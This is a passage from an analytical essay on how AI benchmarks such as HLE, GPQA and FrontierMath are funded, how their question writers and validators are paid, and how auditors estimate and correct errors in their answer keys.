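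A benchmark's makers can also use known errors in the answer key to detect leaks. If a model with search gives the same unlikely wrong answer as the key, it has probably found the key. The makers could keep a few such questions in the public set and leave them out of the score.

Benchmark makers can avoid much of the problem by testing whether answers are searchable before they publish anything. If an agent finds an answer at that stage, it found it in the literature and not in a copy of the benchmark. HLE's makers ran their search audit after the release, when it was already harder to tell which of these sources an answer came from. Private questions stay suitable for this test for longer, but only if the agent's search queries don't reveal them.

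## Paying writers, validators and error finders

By the estimates above, GPQA's validators spent about 1,270 hours on 546 questions. FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab that builds AI tools for scientists, aims to pay people with graduate training in biology the equivalent of $50 to $100 an hour to write, review or attempt its evaluation tasks. At those rates, GPQA's validation alone would have cost between $64,000 and $127,000. The payment rules matter too, because people do more of whatever earns them money, even when it doesn't produce sound questions.

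### What writers could earn

Rein and colleagues paid GPQA's writers a base fee plus bonuses that depended on the validators' answers. A writer earned more if the expert validators agreed with the answer key and the non-experts got the question wrong.

Epoch AI's job advert for FrontierMath writers, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered $2,000 a month for full-time work, plus $300 for each of the easiest acceptable questions and up to $1,000 for each of the hardest. Epoch AI expected writers to earn about $10,000 a month, which would take between 8 and 27 questions, depending on difficulty. Including the monthly payment, each question would then cost between $375 and $1,250. The advert was for up to three people, so most of the 60 or more mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath may have worked on other terms.

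Tier 4 problems are much harder, and each one that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve earned a $7,500 reward, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Participants in the weekend meeting found ten such problems.

For HLE's contest, CAIS and Scale AI promised $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Scale AI sponsored the prizes, and staff from both organisations judged the questions.

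The pool comes to about $38 for each of the roughly 13,000 drafts that passed the model filter, or about $7 for each of the 70,000 attempts. At FutureHouse's rates, $38 buys between 23 and 46 minutes of an expert's time, which is not much for a question that up to six models must get wrong. Most writers got less than the average, because only about 4% of the drafts that passed the filter could win anything. For comparison, Outlier's recruiting page, *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, offers up to $318 for each qualifying problem and solution. Outlier is the Scale AI platform that supplied HLE's reviewers.

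### Why people wrote for HLE anyway

Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the HLE paper, and contributors' accounts suggest that this mattered to them. One contributor, on a personal page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports 14 accepted questions and a total prize of $500, or about $36 per question. The contributor also celebrates a new Erdős number of 3, which came from sharing an author list with the mathematician Richard Stanley. An Erdős number counts the co-authorship links between a researcher and the mathematician Paul Erdős.

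Employers valued the credit too. Two researchers at Queen Mary University of London were among the top prize winners, and the university's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of "Humanity's Last Exam"* (2026) gives as much space to their co-authorship of a *Nature* paper as to the contest. Tung Nguyen, second in the list of contributors, told Texas A&M (2026) that the exam helps people understand where AI systems are strong and where they struggle. His comment is weak evidence about motives, because people rarely bring up prize money when their university interviews them.

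*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that HLE's makers reopened the platform after the initial release because researchers had asked to contribute. The prize deadline of November 1, 2024 had passed, but they received thousands more submissions. The prizes probably drew attention to the project at the start, but many people were evidently willing to write questions without them.

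Co-authorship costs the organisers almost nothing, but it mainly rewards the first accepted question, which makes someone an author. Later ones only move their name up the list. HLE has about 2.5 public questions per contributor, so most people probably stopped after one or a few. For them, the easiest way to become an author was to write one question that the models failed and that reviewers had no reason to reject.

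### What a writer who only wants the money would do

Suppose a writer can produce a clear, hard question, an easy question or one with a wrong answer key. In this invented example, experts match the key on 75% of the clear, hard questions, non-experts miss 70% and the models fail 50%. These rates are 95%, 20% and 5% for easy questions, and 10%, 75% and 98% for questions with wrong keys. The table shows the share of the maximum payment that the writer can expect under each of three payment rules.

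| Type of question | Equal bonuses for each of two expert matches and three non-expert misses | One bonus, if both experts match and at least two of three non-experts miss | One payment, if the models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and hard | 72% | 44% | 50% |
| Easy | 50% | 9% | 5% |
| Wrong key | 49% | Under 1% | 98% |

Under the first rule, a writer earns about two-thirds as much for a question with a wrong answer key as for a clear, hard question, because non-experts will get it wrong even if the writer put little work into it. The second rule removes this reward by paying for non-experts' mistakes only when the experts agree. Under the third rule, a question with a wrong key is the most profitable kind a writer can produce.

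If a clear, hard question takes five hours to write and a careless one with a wrong answer key takes half an hour, the careless writer earns about seven times as much per hour as the careful one under the first rule and 20 times as much under the third. Only under the second rule does the careful writer earn more, about five times as much. A benchmark maker who hires writers can also dismiss the careless ones, which is harder in an open contest.

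Even the second rule has a side effect, because the safest way to earn the bonus is to ask about something that every specialist knows but outsiders can't find, such as an unwritten convention of the field. Such a question is sound, but it tests insider knowledge more than reasoning. Writers also have no reason to write questions that half the specialists would get wrong, although a benchmark for frontier models needs some of these.

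FrontierMath's commissions pay more than three times as much for the hardest questions as for the easiest, which gives writers a reason to exaggerate difficulty. Epoch AI set standard criteria for difficulty, but it also expected the writers to review one another's questions, and a writer who is generous to a colleague may hope for the same in return. The advert offered no separate fee for reviewing, although this was the work most likely to catch errors. A full-time writer earning $8,000 a month in question fees would lose about $380 for each day spent reviewing.

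Tier 4's reward resembles the third rule but pays much more. The participants' reputations were probably its best protection, since they were a small group of mathematicians working alongside colleagues from their own fields. Epoch AI also had a panel of judges assess the problems and choose the best one, partly by how long they expected AI to be unable to solve it. AI would keep failing a problem whose official answer was wrong, so that criterion is safe only if the judges have checked the solution.

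HLE's contest was less crude than the third rule because its organisers could award prizes for quality or novelty. But a writer who only wanted money would still have submitted many drafts, since submissions were free and one lucky question could earn $5,000. Such a writer would also have favoured questions about obscure facts, which take little time to write and which few reviewers could check.

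### Did HLE's incentives cause its errors?

FutureHouse tested its literature research agents on HLE's chemistry and biology questions, found many of the questions puzzling and asked experts to review the answers. It concluded that published research contradicted nearly a third of the answers, and it blamed the way HLE had collected its questions. Writers had to submit questions that the models got wrong, but reviewers did not have to verify a rationale if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse thinks this produced "gotcha" questions so contorted that even the writers and reviewers lost track of what the questions meant.

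One of its examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objects that scientists have only ever made five atoms of it, that it is predicted to be a solid and may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published figures for noble gases on Earth leave it out. A model that sensibly answers radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, is marked wrong, which helps the question pass the filter.

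A second example looks more like an honest mistake. The question asks how long a single-dose ampule may be used after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the listed answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official pharmacy standard as requiring immediate use, with the one-hour limit applying only to vials. They found public slides that could easily mislead a reader on this point, so a writer on a fixed salary could have made the same mistake.

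HLE's makers replied that judging these questions takes several experts and a response from the writer, that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The last point doesn't defend a third example, about what adult snakeflies "have been recorded feeding on", because the answer depends on what people have recorded. The answer key gives nectar, but FutureHouse could find no good source for it. The rationale rules out several other options because they are native to New Zealand, which has no snakeflies, but this doesn't rule out fungus, another of the options.

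In their reply, HLE's makers mostly discuss how many answers are wrong and say little about why. The paper's only claim about incentives is that the prizes and co-authorship attracted qualified experts. HLE's makers could fairly add that they told writers, in the call for questions, to avoid trick questions.

FutureHouse's explanation is plausible, but the errors alone can't establish it. Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys even if every writer is honest, as the calculation in an earlier section showed. FrontierMath also had many errors, although its original writers did not have to defeat a model to earn their fees. The best evidence for FutureHouse's view is that, in HLE's first audit, writers with low acceptance rates tended to produce imprecise questions. Writers who submit anything that defeats the models would likely show this pattern,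 but so would writers who are bad at writing questions.

If incentives caused the errors, co-authorship was probably a bigger problem than the prizes, because any accepted question could make its writer an author, while the organisers chose the 550 winning questions individually. They could check this by comparing the error rates of the winning questions and the others.

More money for checking would have helped whatever the cause. At FutureHouse's rates, the 1,250 hours estimated earlier for having two experts solve every public question would cost $62,500 to $125,000, at most a quarter of the prize pool. That estimate assumes 15 minutes per attempt. A more realistic hour would raise the cost to between $250,000 and $500,000, so the organisers would have had to give up at least half of the prizes or find more money.

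### Paying validators

A benchmark maker can pay validators for their effort, for answers that match the answer key, or for objections that turn out to be right, but each method encourages a different kind of bad work.

Hourly pay with a minimum time, such as GPQA's 15 minutes for non-experts, discourages rushing, but a validator can leave the page open and do something else. A fixed fee per review rewards rushing. At $5 a review, a validator who spends three minutes on each earns $100 an hour, while one who spends half an hour on each earns $10.

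Paying validators when their answers match the key gives them a reason to try hard. This is useful for non-experts, whose failures mean little if they gave up early, but it also tempts them to ask a chatbot. The bonus creates a more serious problem with expert validators because it rewards agreement with the key even if the key is wrong. An expert who suspects that the writer has made a common mistake can earn the bonus by repeating it, which makes the error look like a consensus.

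Paying experts for successful objections gives them a reason to report mistakes. But if a rejected objection costs them nothing, they also have a reason to object to every question, which a small penalty helps prevent. If a successful objection earns $50 and a rejected one costs $10, an expert makes money on average only when the chance of success is above one in six. The rulings must also be fair, which is difficult if the people making them would rather keep the question.

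Benchmark makers can also plant a few questions with wrong answer keys. If they plant five, a validator who approves everything will miss them all, while one who catches 60% of such errors has only a 1% chance of doing so. This tests attention better than expertise, because an altered number is easier to notice than a misconception the validator shares.

### Bounties for errors

Scale AI and CAIS started a bug bounty for HLE soon after its release and ended it on March 21, 2025. They asked for reports of major errors that affected a question or its answer, and excluded typos. If several people reported the same error, only the first could earn a reward. The organisers announced no amounts and reserved the right to pay nothing, however serious the error. They also disqualified anyone who discussed an error publicly, though they promised to publish a list of the reported bugs.

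These terms resemble those of a software security programme, and even call errors "vulnerabilities". Someone who finds a security flaw can usually demonstrate it, but an expert who spots a wrong answer about snakeflies has to persuade the organisers. With no stated reward, an expert had little reason to spend a day assembling the evidence.

The bounty also excluded employees, contractors and affiliates of both organisations. Taken literally, this rule probably excluded the Outlier reviewers, who had read more of HLE's questions than almost anyone else. Without such a rule, reviewers could let an error pass and collect a reward for it later. Question writers could do something similar by having a friend report a mistake they already knew about.

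How large a bounty needs to be depends on how rare the errors are. If an expert's time is worth *w* dollars an hour, checking a question takes *t* hours and a share *e* of the questions are faulty, the expert breaks even at a bounty of

*w t* / *e*.

If an expert charges $50 to $100 an hour and spends one hour on each question, and 10% of the questions contain errors, the bounty would have to be $500 to $1,000 per error to cover the expert's time. Once the error rate falls to 2%, it would have to be $2,500 to $5,000. These figures assume that the expert checks questions at random, finds every error and always convinces the organisers. When reports stop arriving, the remaining errors may therefore just cost more to find than the bounty pays.

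Besiroglu and colleagues announced in November 2024 that they would expand FrontierMath's error bounty and increase the rewards, but did not state any amounts. Because nearly all the problems are private, only the few people with access can look for errors, whereas anyone who downloaded HLE's questions could check them. A reader found the fault in FrontierMath's public sample problem in about five minutes without a bounty, which suggests that keeping a benchmark private prevents a lot of free checking.

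### Paying people to take the test

Epoch AI also paid mathematicians to attempt FrontierMath's problems so it could compare models with people. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced an event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on March 30, 2025, with $150 for each participant and a $10,000 prize pool. About 40 people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Most teams were roughly half undergraduates and half subject experts. They had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. Epoch AI dropped a 24th problem because its writer was one of the contestants.

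Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* lists prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three teams, and $150 for each of the other participants. The top three prizes would total only $2,200 if each team shared one prize, but between $8,800 and $11,000 if each member received the full amount, which fits the announced pool. The $150 payment works out to $33 an hour, well below FutureHouse's rates.

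The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Epoch AI then adjusted for the difference in difficulty between the competition and the full benchmark, which raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. It put the most informative human baseline at 30% to 50%. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment, with good reason, since the same calculation gave o4-mini about 37%, although the model had scored only 19% on the full benchmark.

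The scoring may also have lowered the human result slightly. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem and an extra point for each of five subject areas in which they solved at least one problem. Epoch AI wanted answers from several areas, and the extra points gave teams a reason to spread their effort. But it reported the share of problems solved, which teams had not been trying to maximise. A team could reasonably skip an easier problem to try an advanced one in a new area, even if that lowered its percentage.

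A larger problem is that no team had experts in all four advanced areas, and no prize could have fixed that on the day. The competition supports a rough comparison between o4-mini and small teams working for an afternoon, but it is much weaker evidence of what specialists could do with the hours or days that a typical FrontierMath problem requires.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI, whose models FrontierMath tests, provided most of the benchmark's funding. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned the 300 problems that form the benchmark's core. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the problems and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors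 don't have the same access to them.

The size of the commission is not public. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post criticising the arrangement, used Epoch AI's job adverts to estimate a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. With 300 problems, the commenter's lowest estimate would fall to about $190,000.

Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It had asked for permission to name the company, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20. Epoch AI then thanked OpenAI in the paper for its "support", but explained who owned the problems and who could see the solutions only after the critical post had appeared.

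Many contributors had not known either. They had signed nondisclosure agreements and avoided ordinary email to keep the problems away from AI developers, while one developer was receiving the problems and solutions under contract. In a reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing who funded the work. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. It later said that it had always been free to tell all of them this much, so the contract does not explain why many never heard that an AI company was involved.

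Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Several readers asked for it in writing, but one contributor doubted that this would help, since nobody outside OpenAI could check. Others pointed out that a company that can run the benchmark whenever it likes can benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score.

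The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check on such advantages, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had finished the held-out set and run its own test of o3.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. It did so for the 2025 Tier 4 meeting, stating on the meeting's website that OpenAI was paying and had access to all the problems except some that were held out. Contributors could then decide whether to take part, but OpenAI still had an advantage over other developers.

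Epoch AI also changed the ownership for FrontierMath: Open Problems, its later collection of unsolved problems, which it owns outright and for which it had support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check solutions, and Epoch AI uses the proceeds to add problems, mainly to pay mathematicians. Rival AI developers can now buy the same access as OpenAI, but so far OpenAI is the only developer to have bought it.

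## Estimating how many answers are wrong from a sample

An error bounty finds individual mistakes but doesn't show how many are left, since a lack of reports can mean either that the answer key is good or that few people looked. To estimate how many remain, someone has to check a random sample of questions thoroughly and extrapolate to the rest.

### Drawing and checking the sample

The sample has to be random, because auditors who choose questions that look suspicious will find a higher error rate than the benchmark has overall. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, researchers fixed a sample of 150 of the 959 items before anyone began checking them for errors. They ranked the items with a hash function, which turns any text into an effectively random number, and published the seed. Anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked the items by hand.

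The auditors sampled five groups of items separately and found one problem in total. Two of the groups had 200 items each, and the auditors checked only 15 from each. Finding no problems in 15 items is compatible with an error rate as high as 17% in the whole group, so it is weak evidence that the group has few errors. A benchmark maker who wants an error rate for each subject needs a large enough sample from each.

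Auditors should solve each question before seeing the answer key, and give their own verdicts before seeing one another's. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), a study of decisions governed by written rules, similarly had three reviewers examine 400 random items independently, without seeing the reference answers or models' judgements. The reviewers discussed disagreements only afterwards. They found that 389 of the items contained the change the researchers had meant to make.

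Both audits assumed the original facts or labels were correct and checked only what the researchers had built from them. This makes an audit much faster, but it isn't possible for HLE or GPQA, because the original answers themselves are in doubt.

When an auditor rejects an answer key, the question writer should have a chance to reply, because the writer may know of evidence the auditor missed. The expert disagreement rate is the share of questions on which auditors still reject the key after any reply. It is also worth publishing the verdicts from before the replies, as *MisleadQA* does for its audit, so that readers can see how much the discussion changed the results.

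### The margin of error

If auditors reject a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The next table assumes that auditors reject 15% of the questions and that two experts each spend an hour on every question, at FutureHouse's rate of $50 to $100 an hour.

| Questions audited | Margin of error | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
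| 100 | ±7.0 points | 200 | $10,000–$20,000 |
| 200 | ±4.9 points | 400 | $20,000–$40,000 |
| 400 | ±3.5 points | 800 | $40,000–$80,000 |
| 1,600 | ±1.7 points | 3,200 | $160,000–$320,000 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many questions. The first 200 are well worth checking, because a sample of that size can be enough to tell a benchmark with 5% errors from one with 15%. Beyond a few hundred, the money is probably better spent on correcting questions than on enlarging the sample.

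*Humanity's Last Exam* describes a two-round audit of the HLE benchmark. Students solved a sample of questions in full, and the organisers passed the students' objections to the question writers. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised other questions that resembled the faulty ones. They then drew a new sample for the second round, which gave an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%.

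The new sample was necessary because correcting the errors found in a sample makes it cleaner than the rest of the benchmark. Checking the same questions again would underestimate the benchmark's error rate. Correcting the sample alone also has little effect on that rate. Fixing every error found among 200 HLE questions would lower the rate for all 2,500 only from 15.4% to about 14.2%.

The current version of the preprint reports 200 questions for each round, which gives a margin of 5 points either way. An earlier version reported 300, which would give a margin of 4. No whole number of questions out of 200 or 300 comes to 15.4%, so perhaps the auditors left a few questions unresolved (30 out of 195 would fit). With a margin of 5 points, between about 260 and 510 of HLE's 2,500 public questions would have keys that reviewers reject.

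### Mistakes by the auditors

The margin covers only the luck of the draw. Auditors also miss some wrong keys and reject some right ones. If *e* is the true share of wrong keys, *d* the chance that the audit detects a wrong key and *f* the chance that it rejects a right one, the audit will on average report

*p* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose an audit detects 80% of wrong answer keys and rejects 5% of right ones. A reported error rate of 15.4% would then mean that about 14% of the keys are wrong. If the audit detects only 60% of wrong keys and rejects 2% of right ones, the same reported rate would mean that about 23% are wrong. Auditing a larger sample would not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

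For HLE, the true error rate is more likely to be above 15.4% than below it. Writers can correct an auditor who wrongly rejects their answer, but nobody challenges an auditor who wrongly accepts one. For example, a student who solves a chemistry problem with the same false assumption as its writer will agree with the answer, and the question will count as sound. The audit can also count a correct answer as wrong, for example if a writer who could defend it never replies to the organisers' email.

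An error rate of around 15% is unsurprising, because HLE's model filter removed sound questions more often than faulty ones and its reviewers could skip any rationale that took more than five minutes to verify.

### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse published its audit of HLE's text-only biology and chemistry questions on July 23, 2025. The audit began with FutureHouse's own AI agents, which search and read scientific papers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a combination of AI-backed analysis and human review. Experts in the two fields evaluated each answer together with its rationale, rather than solving the questions without seeing the answers.

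FutureHouse found that 29% of the questions had answers that directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

That margin looks too small. At a rate of 29%, the formula above gives a margin of 3.7 points only with a sample of about 580 questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of HLE, which is about 450 questions, including those with images. FutureHouse may have checked about 250 of these and adjusted the margin because that is a large part of a small set. Or 3.7 points may be the standard error, which is about half the 95% margin. This seems likelier, because a standard error of 3.7 points corresponds almost exactly to a sample of 150, a number people tend to choose. The 95% range would then be 22% to 36% instead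 of 25% to 33%.

Even the wider range means that at least a fifth of these answers conflict with published evidence, provided that FutureHouse judged them correctly.

### Two disputed answers

The ampule question from the previous section is the easier one to judge. Its writer conceded in the rationale that using an opened ampule immediately is best practice, so the dispute is only about whether the one-hour limit in the official pharmacy standard covers ampules or just vials. A third person can check this by reading the standard. If FutureHouse is right, the answer key is wrong regardless of how the writer defends it.

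An audit of this question that relied only on an AI literature search could easily have confirmed the wrong answer. FutureHouse had noticed that AI research tools often arrive at "one hour" too, misled by the same public slides that may have misled the writer.

The answer to the oganesson question depends on what its words mean. The writer could reply to FutureHouse that "noble gas" names a column of the periodic table, that oganesson belongs to that column, and that a few atoms in a laboratory are rarer than any natural gas. Some reviewers would accept this reply. But a chemist who answers "radon" has made no mistake in chemistry, so the wording leaves no single right answer, and the question is a key error even if the writer has the better argument.

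### Why the two teams got different rates

In response to FutureHouse, HLE's makers commissioned a further review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that this review found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rises to 25% when every question on which at least one expert disagreed is counted, which the paper considers close to FutureHouse's setting.

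| | FutureHouse | HLE's makers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Text-only biology and chemistry | Biology, chemistry and health |
| What counts against a key | Conflict with peer-reviewed evidence | Reviewers still reject it at the end |
| Reply from the writer | No | Yes |
| Reviewers | Close to one per question, in the view of HLE's makers | Several per question |
| "Most plausible option" questions | The answer needs its own support | The answer need only beat the other options |
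| Result | 29% | 18%, or 25% if one dissent is enough |

The counting rule seems to explain 7 of the 11 points between 29% and 18%, and the other 4 are within FutureHouse's margin if that margin is really 7 points. However, the 25% isn't quite what a single reviewer would have found, because when any one of several experts can flag a question, each additional reviewer adds another chance of a false alarm.

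If 15% of answer keys are wrong, and each reviewer independently rejects 80% of the wrong keys and 5% of the right ones, one reviewer would reject the key on 16% of questions. With three reviewers, a majority would reject it on 14%, but at least one would reject it on 27%. If FutureHouse relied on about one reviewer per question, a comparable figure from HLE's makers would probably be below 25%, and the counting rule would explain less of the gap than they suggest.

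The difference in the number of reviewers is mostly procedural, and the two teams could resolve it by publishing every verdict. Their other differences are about what an answer key should be.

The largest issue is what counts as an error. Published papers can be wrong or out of date, and HLE deliberately includes answers from contributors' own laboratory experience, so a conflict with the literature doesn't prove that HLE's answer is wrong. But someone using HLE to compare models has good reason to prefer FutureHouse's standard, because a model that follows the published evidence loses a point on such a question, and outsiders can't confirm that the model's answer was wrong.

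Replies from writers improve an audit when they contain something reviewers can check. For example, FutureHouse could have counted a question as an error because its search missed the only paper that confirms the answer, a decades-old one that the writer could cite. A reply that only makes the writer's reasoning sound sensible helps much less, because reviewers may defer to a confident explanation, as GPQA's experts may have done. HLE's 18% estimate would be more convincing if its makers reported how many objections the writers overcame with a source and how many with an argument.

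The "most plausible option" defence is fair when a question asks for that, but the snakefly question asks what has been recorded. FutureHouse cited a study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and related insects, which found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. The pollen suggests that the insects visit flowers, so nectar is a plausible guess, but the study doesn't show that they eat it.

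Both teams also had a stake in the result. FutureHouse builds agents whose answers had been marked wrong on HLE, and HLE's makers were defending their own benchmark. An auditor with no connection to either team would be preferable, and could sort questions into confirmed, refuted and unresolved instead of using only two categories. The 7-point gap between 18% and 25% consists of questions on which at least one expert objected and was overruled or persuaded. Some of those probably belong in the unresolved group.

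On the evidence so far, between a fifth and a quarter of HLE's biology and chemistry answers are probably unfit for scoring models. That share is higher than for the benchmark as a whole but slightly lower than FutureHouse's headline figure.

### How wrong keys limit the top score

If a share *e* of the questions have faulty keys, a model that correctly answers a share *a* of the sound questions and matches a share *m* of the faulty keys will score

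(1 − *e*)*a* + *em*.

A perfect solver has *a* = 1 and usually matches few faulty keys. If 15.4% of HLE's keys are faulty and the solver matches none of them, it scores 84.6%. Given the audit's margin of error, this ceiling is between 80% and 90%. For biology and chemistry, it would be 82% using the HLE team's figure and 71% using FutureHouse's.

The current record on HLE is 74.2%, which Claude Fable 5.2 scored with tools. If the ceiling is 84.6%, the model answered about 88% of the sound questions correctly, and only about 10 points of real improvement remain, rather than 26. That 88% falls to 86% if the model also matched a tenth of the faulty answer keys.

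High scores also limit how many answers in the key can be wrong. A model that scores 74.2% disagrees with the key on 25.8% of the questions, so at most 25.8% of the key's answers can be wrong, unless the model gave some of the same wrong answers. This limit is a useful check on any audit, but a model that memorised the public answers or found them online would repeat the key's errors and make the key look more accurate than it is.

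### How wrong keys affect rankings

Faulty keys lower every model's score, so they distort comparisons between models less than absolute scores, but they can still reverse a small lead. Suppose one model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and matches 5% of the faulty keys, while another answers 88% correctly and matches 20%. If 15.4% of the keys are faulty, the first model scores 76.9% and the second 77.5%. The weaker model scores higher because it makes more of the same mistakes as the question writers. For example, it might have learned from the misleading slides about ampules, while the stronger model learned from the pharmacy standard.

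In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected a large part of HLE, partly with the help of AI models. They compared seven models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, averaging five runs per question. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer key they had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
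|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections raised every model's overall score by about 8 to 12 points and left the order unchanged, apart from breaking a tie. This suggests that the original HLE scores can still be used to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, so about a third of it came from questions that Zhai and colleagues considered faulty. A change of that size could have reversed the order of two models that started only two points apart.

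On the changed questions, though, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro had matched the original answer keys about 5 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2. Some of those matches were probably legitimate, since a correction to a question's wording can leave the key unchanged. The others gave the two models an accidental advantage, as in the invented example.

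These scores need some caution because Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have the same original scores in both columns, which may be a copying error. The gains in Zhai and colleagues' text also differ from those in their table by up to about one point.

The margins of error that benchmark makers print beside scores do not account for wrong answers in the key. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives GPT-5's score on HLE as 25.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points. That margin covers only how much the score might vary with a different selection of questions.

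### Confidence on faulty questions

Wrong answer keys also distort measurements of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. On HLE, each model gives a confidence level with every answer. These levels are used to compute a calibration error, which is large when a model is often confident and wrong. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer with 95% confidence looks overconfident. Zhai and colleagues found that, on the questions they changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the corrections, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 70% to 28%. Across all questions, GPT-5.2's error fell less, from 45% to 36%.

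Faulty answer keys can't explain most of the overconfidence that HLE reported at launch. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89% and answered 2.7% of the questions correctly. Even if it had correctly answered all of the 15% or so of questions with faulty keys, it would still have been wrong on more than four-fifths of the benchmark, with stated confidence near 100%. Faulty keys matter more for current models, which answer most sound questions correctly, so a larger share of their apparent confident mistakes are errors in the key.

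### Scoring only the vetted questions

FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a subset of HLE validated by both FutureHouse's AI tools and its experts. The dataset page lists 149 questions, while HLE has up to 450 in these subjects. The subset therefore leaves out far more than the 29% that conflicted with the literature, so a question's absence from it is not evidence of an error.

The subset should have a much better answer key than the full benchmark, but it favours questions whose answers are well documented in published papers, and an AI agent with literature search is especially likely to find those answers. It also has only 149 questions, so a model that scores 74% has a margin of error of 7 points either way, compared with less than 2 points on all 2,500. Two models would usually have to differ by about 10 points for the subset to distinguish them, and the leading models are often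 closer than that.

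## Correcting a whole benchmark with the help of AI models

Auditing a sample gives an estimate of how many answer keys are wrong but leaves nearly all the wrong ones uncorrected. To correct them, someone has to check every question, which for FrontierMath would take specialists thousands of hours. Once models can solve most of the questions, they can check the keys first, and experts need to look closely only where a model flags a key as possibly wrong. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath with AI assistance in 2026, and a team at Alibaba did the same for HLE. But this approach gives models some influence over the keys used to score them.

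### FrontierMath's error estimates, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from second reviews of a random subsample that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had errors. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%, counting fatally ambiguous problem statements, wrong answer keys and faulty verification scripts. Epoch AI had been correcting errors as it found them and knew of uncorrected ones in only 2% of problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

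The article's conclusion depended on that assumption. In all the runs Epoch AI had collected, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that further runs would raise this to 70% at most, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models. It turned out that 43% of the problems in those tiers were faulty, the same as the share that no model had solved. The two groups can't have matched exactly, but many of the problems that looked too hard were probably faulty.

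More faults emerged in January 2026, when Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model had not received credit it deserved on two of the 48 private problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that one fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade stored answers. The other was in the problem statement, so models had to attempt the problem again, and Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Together, the two problems were worth about four percentage points, which is large relative to the model's total of 31%.

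A notice of May 11, 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. It released version 2 on June 12, with these changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
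| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

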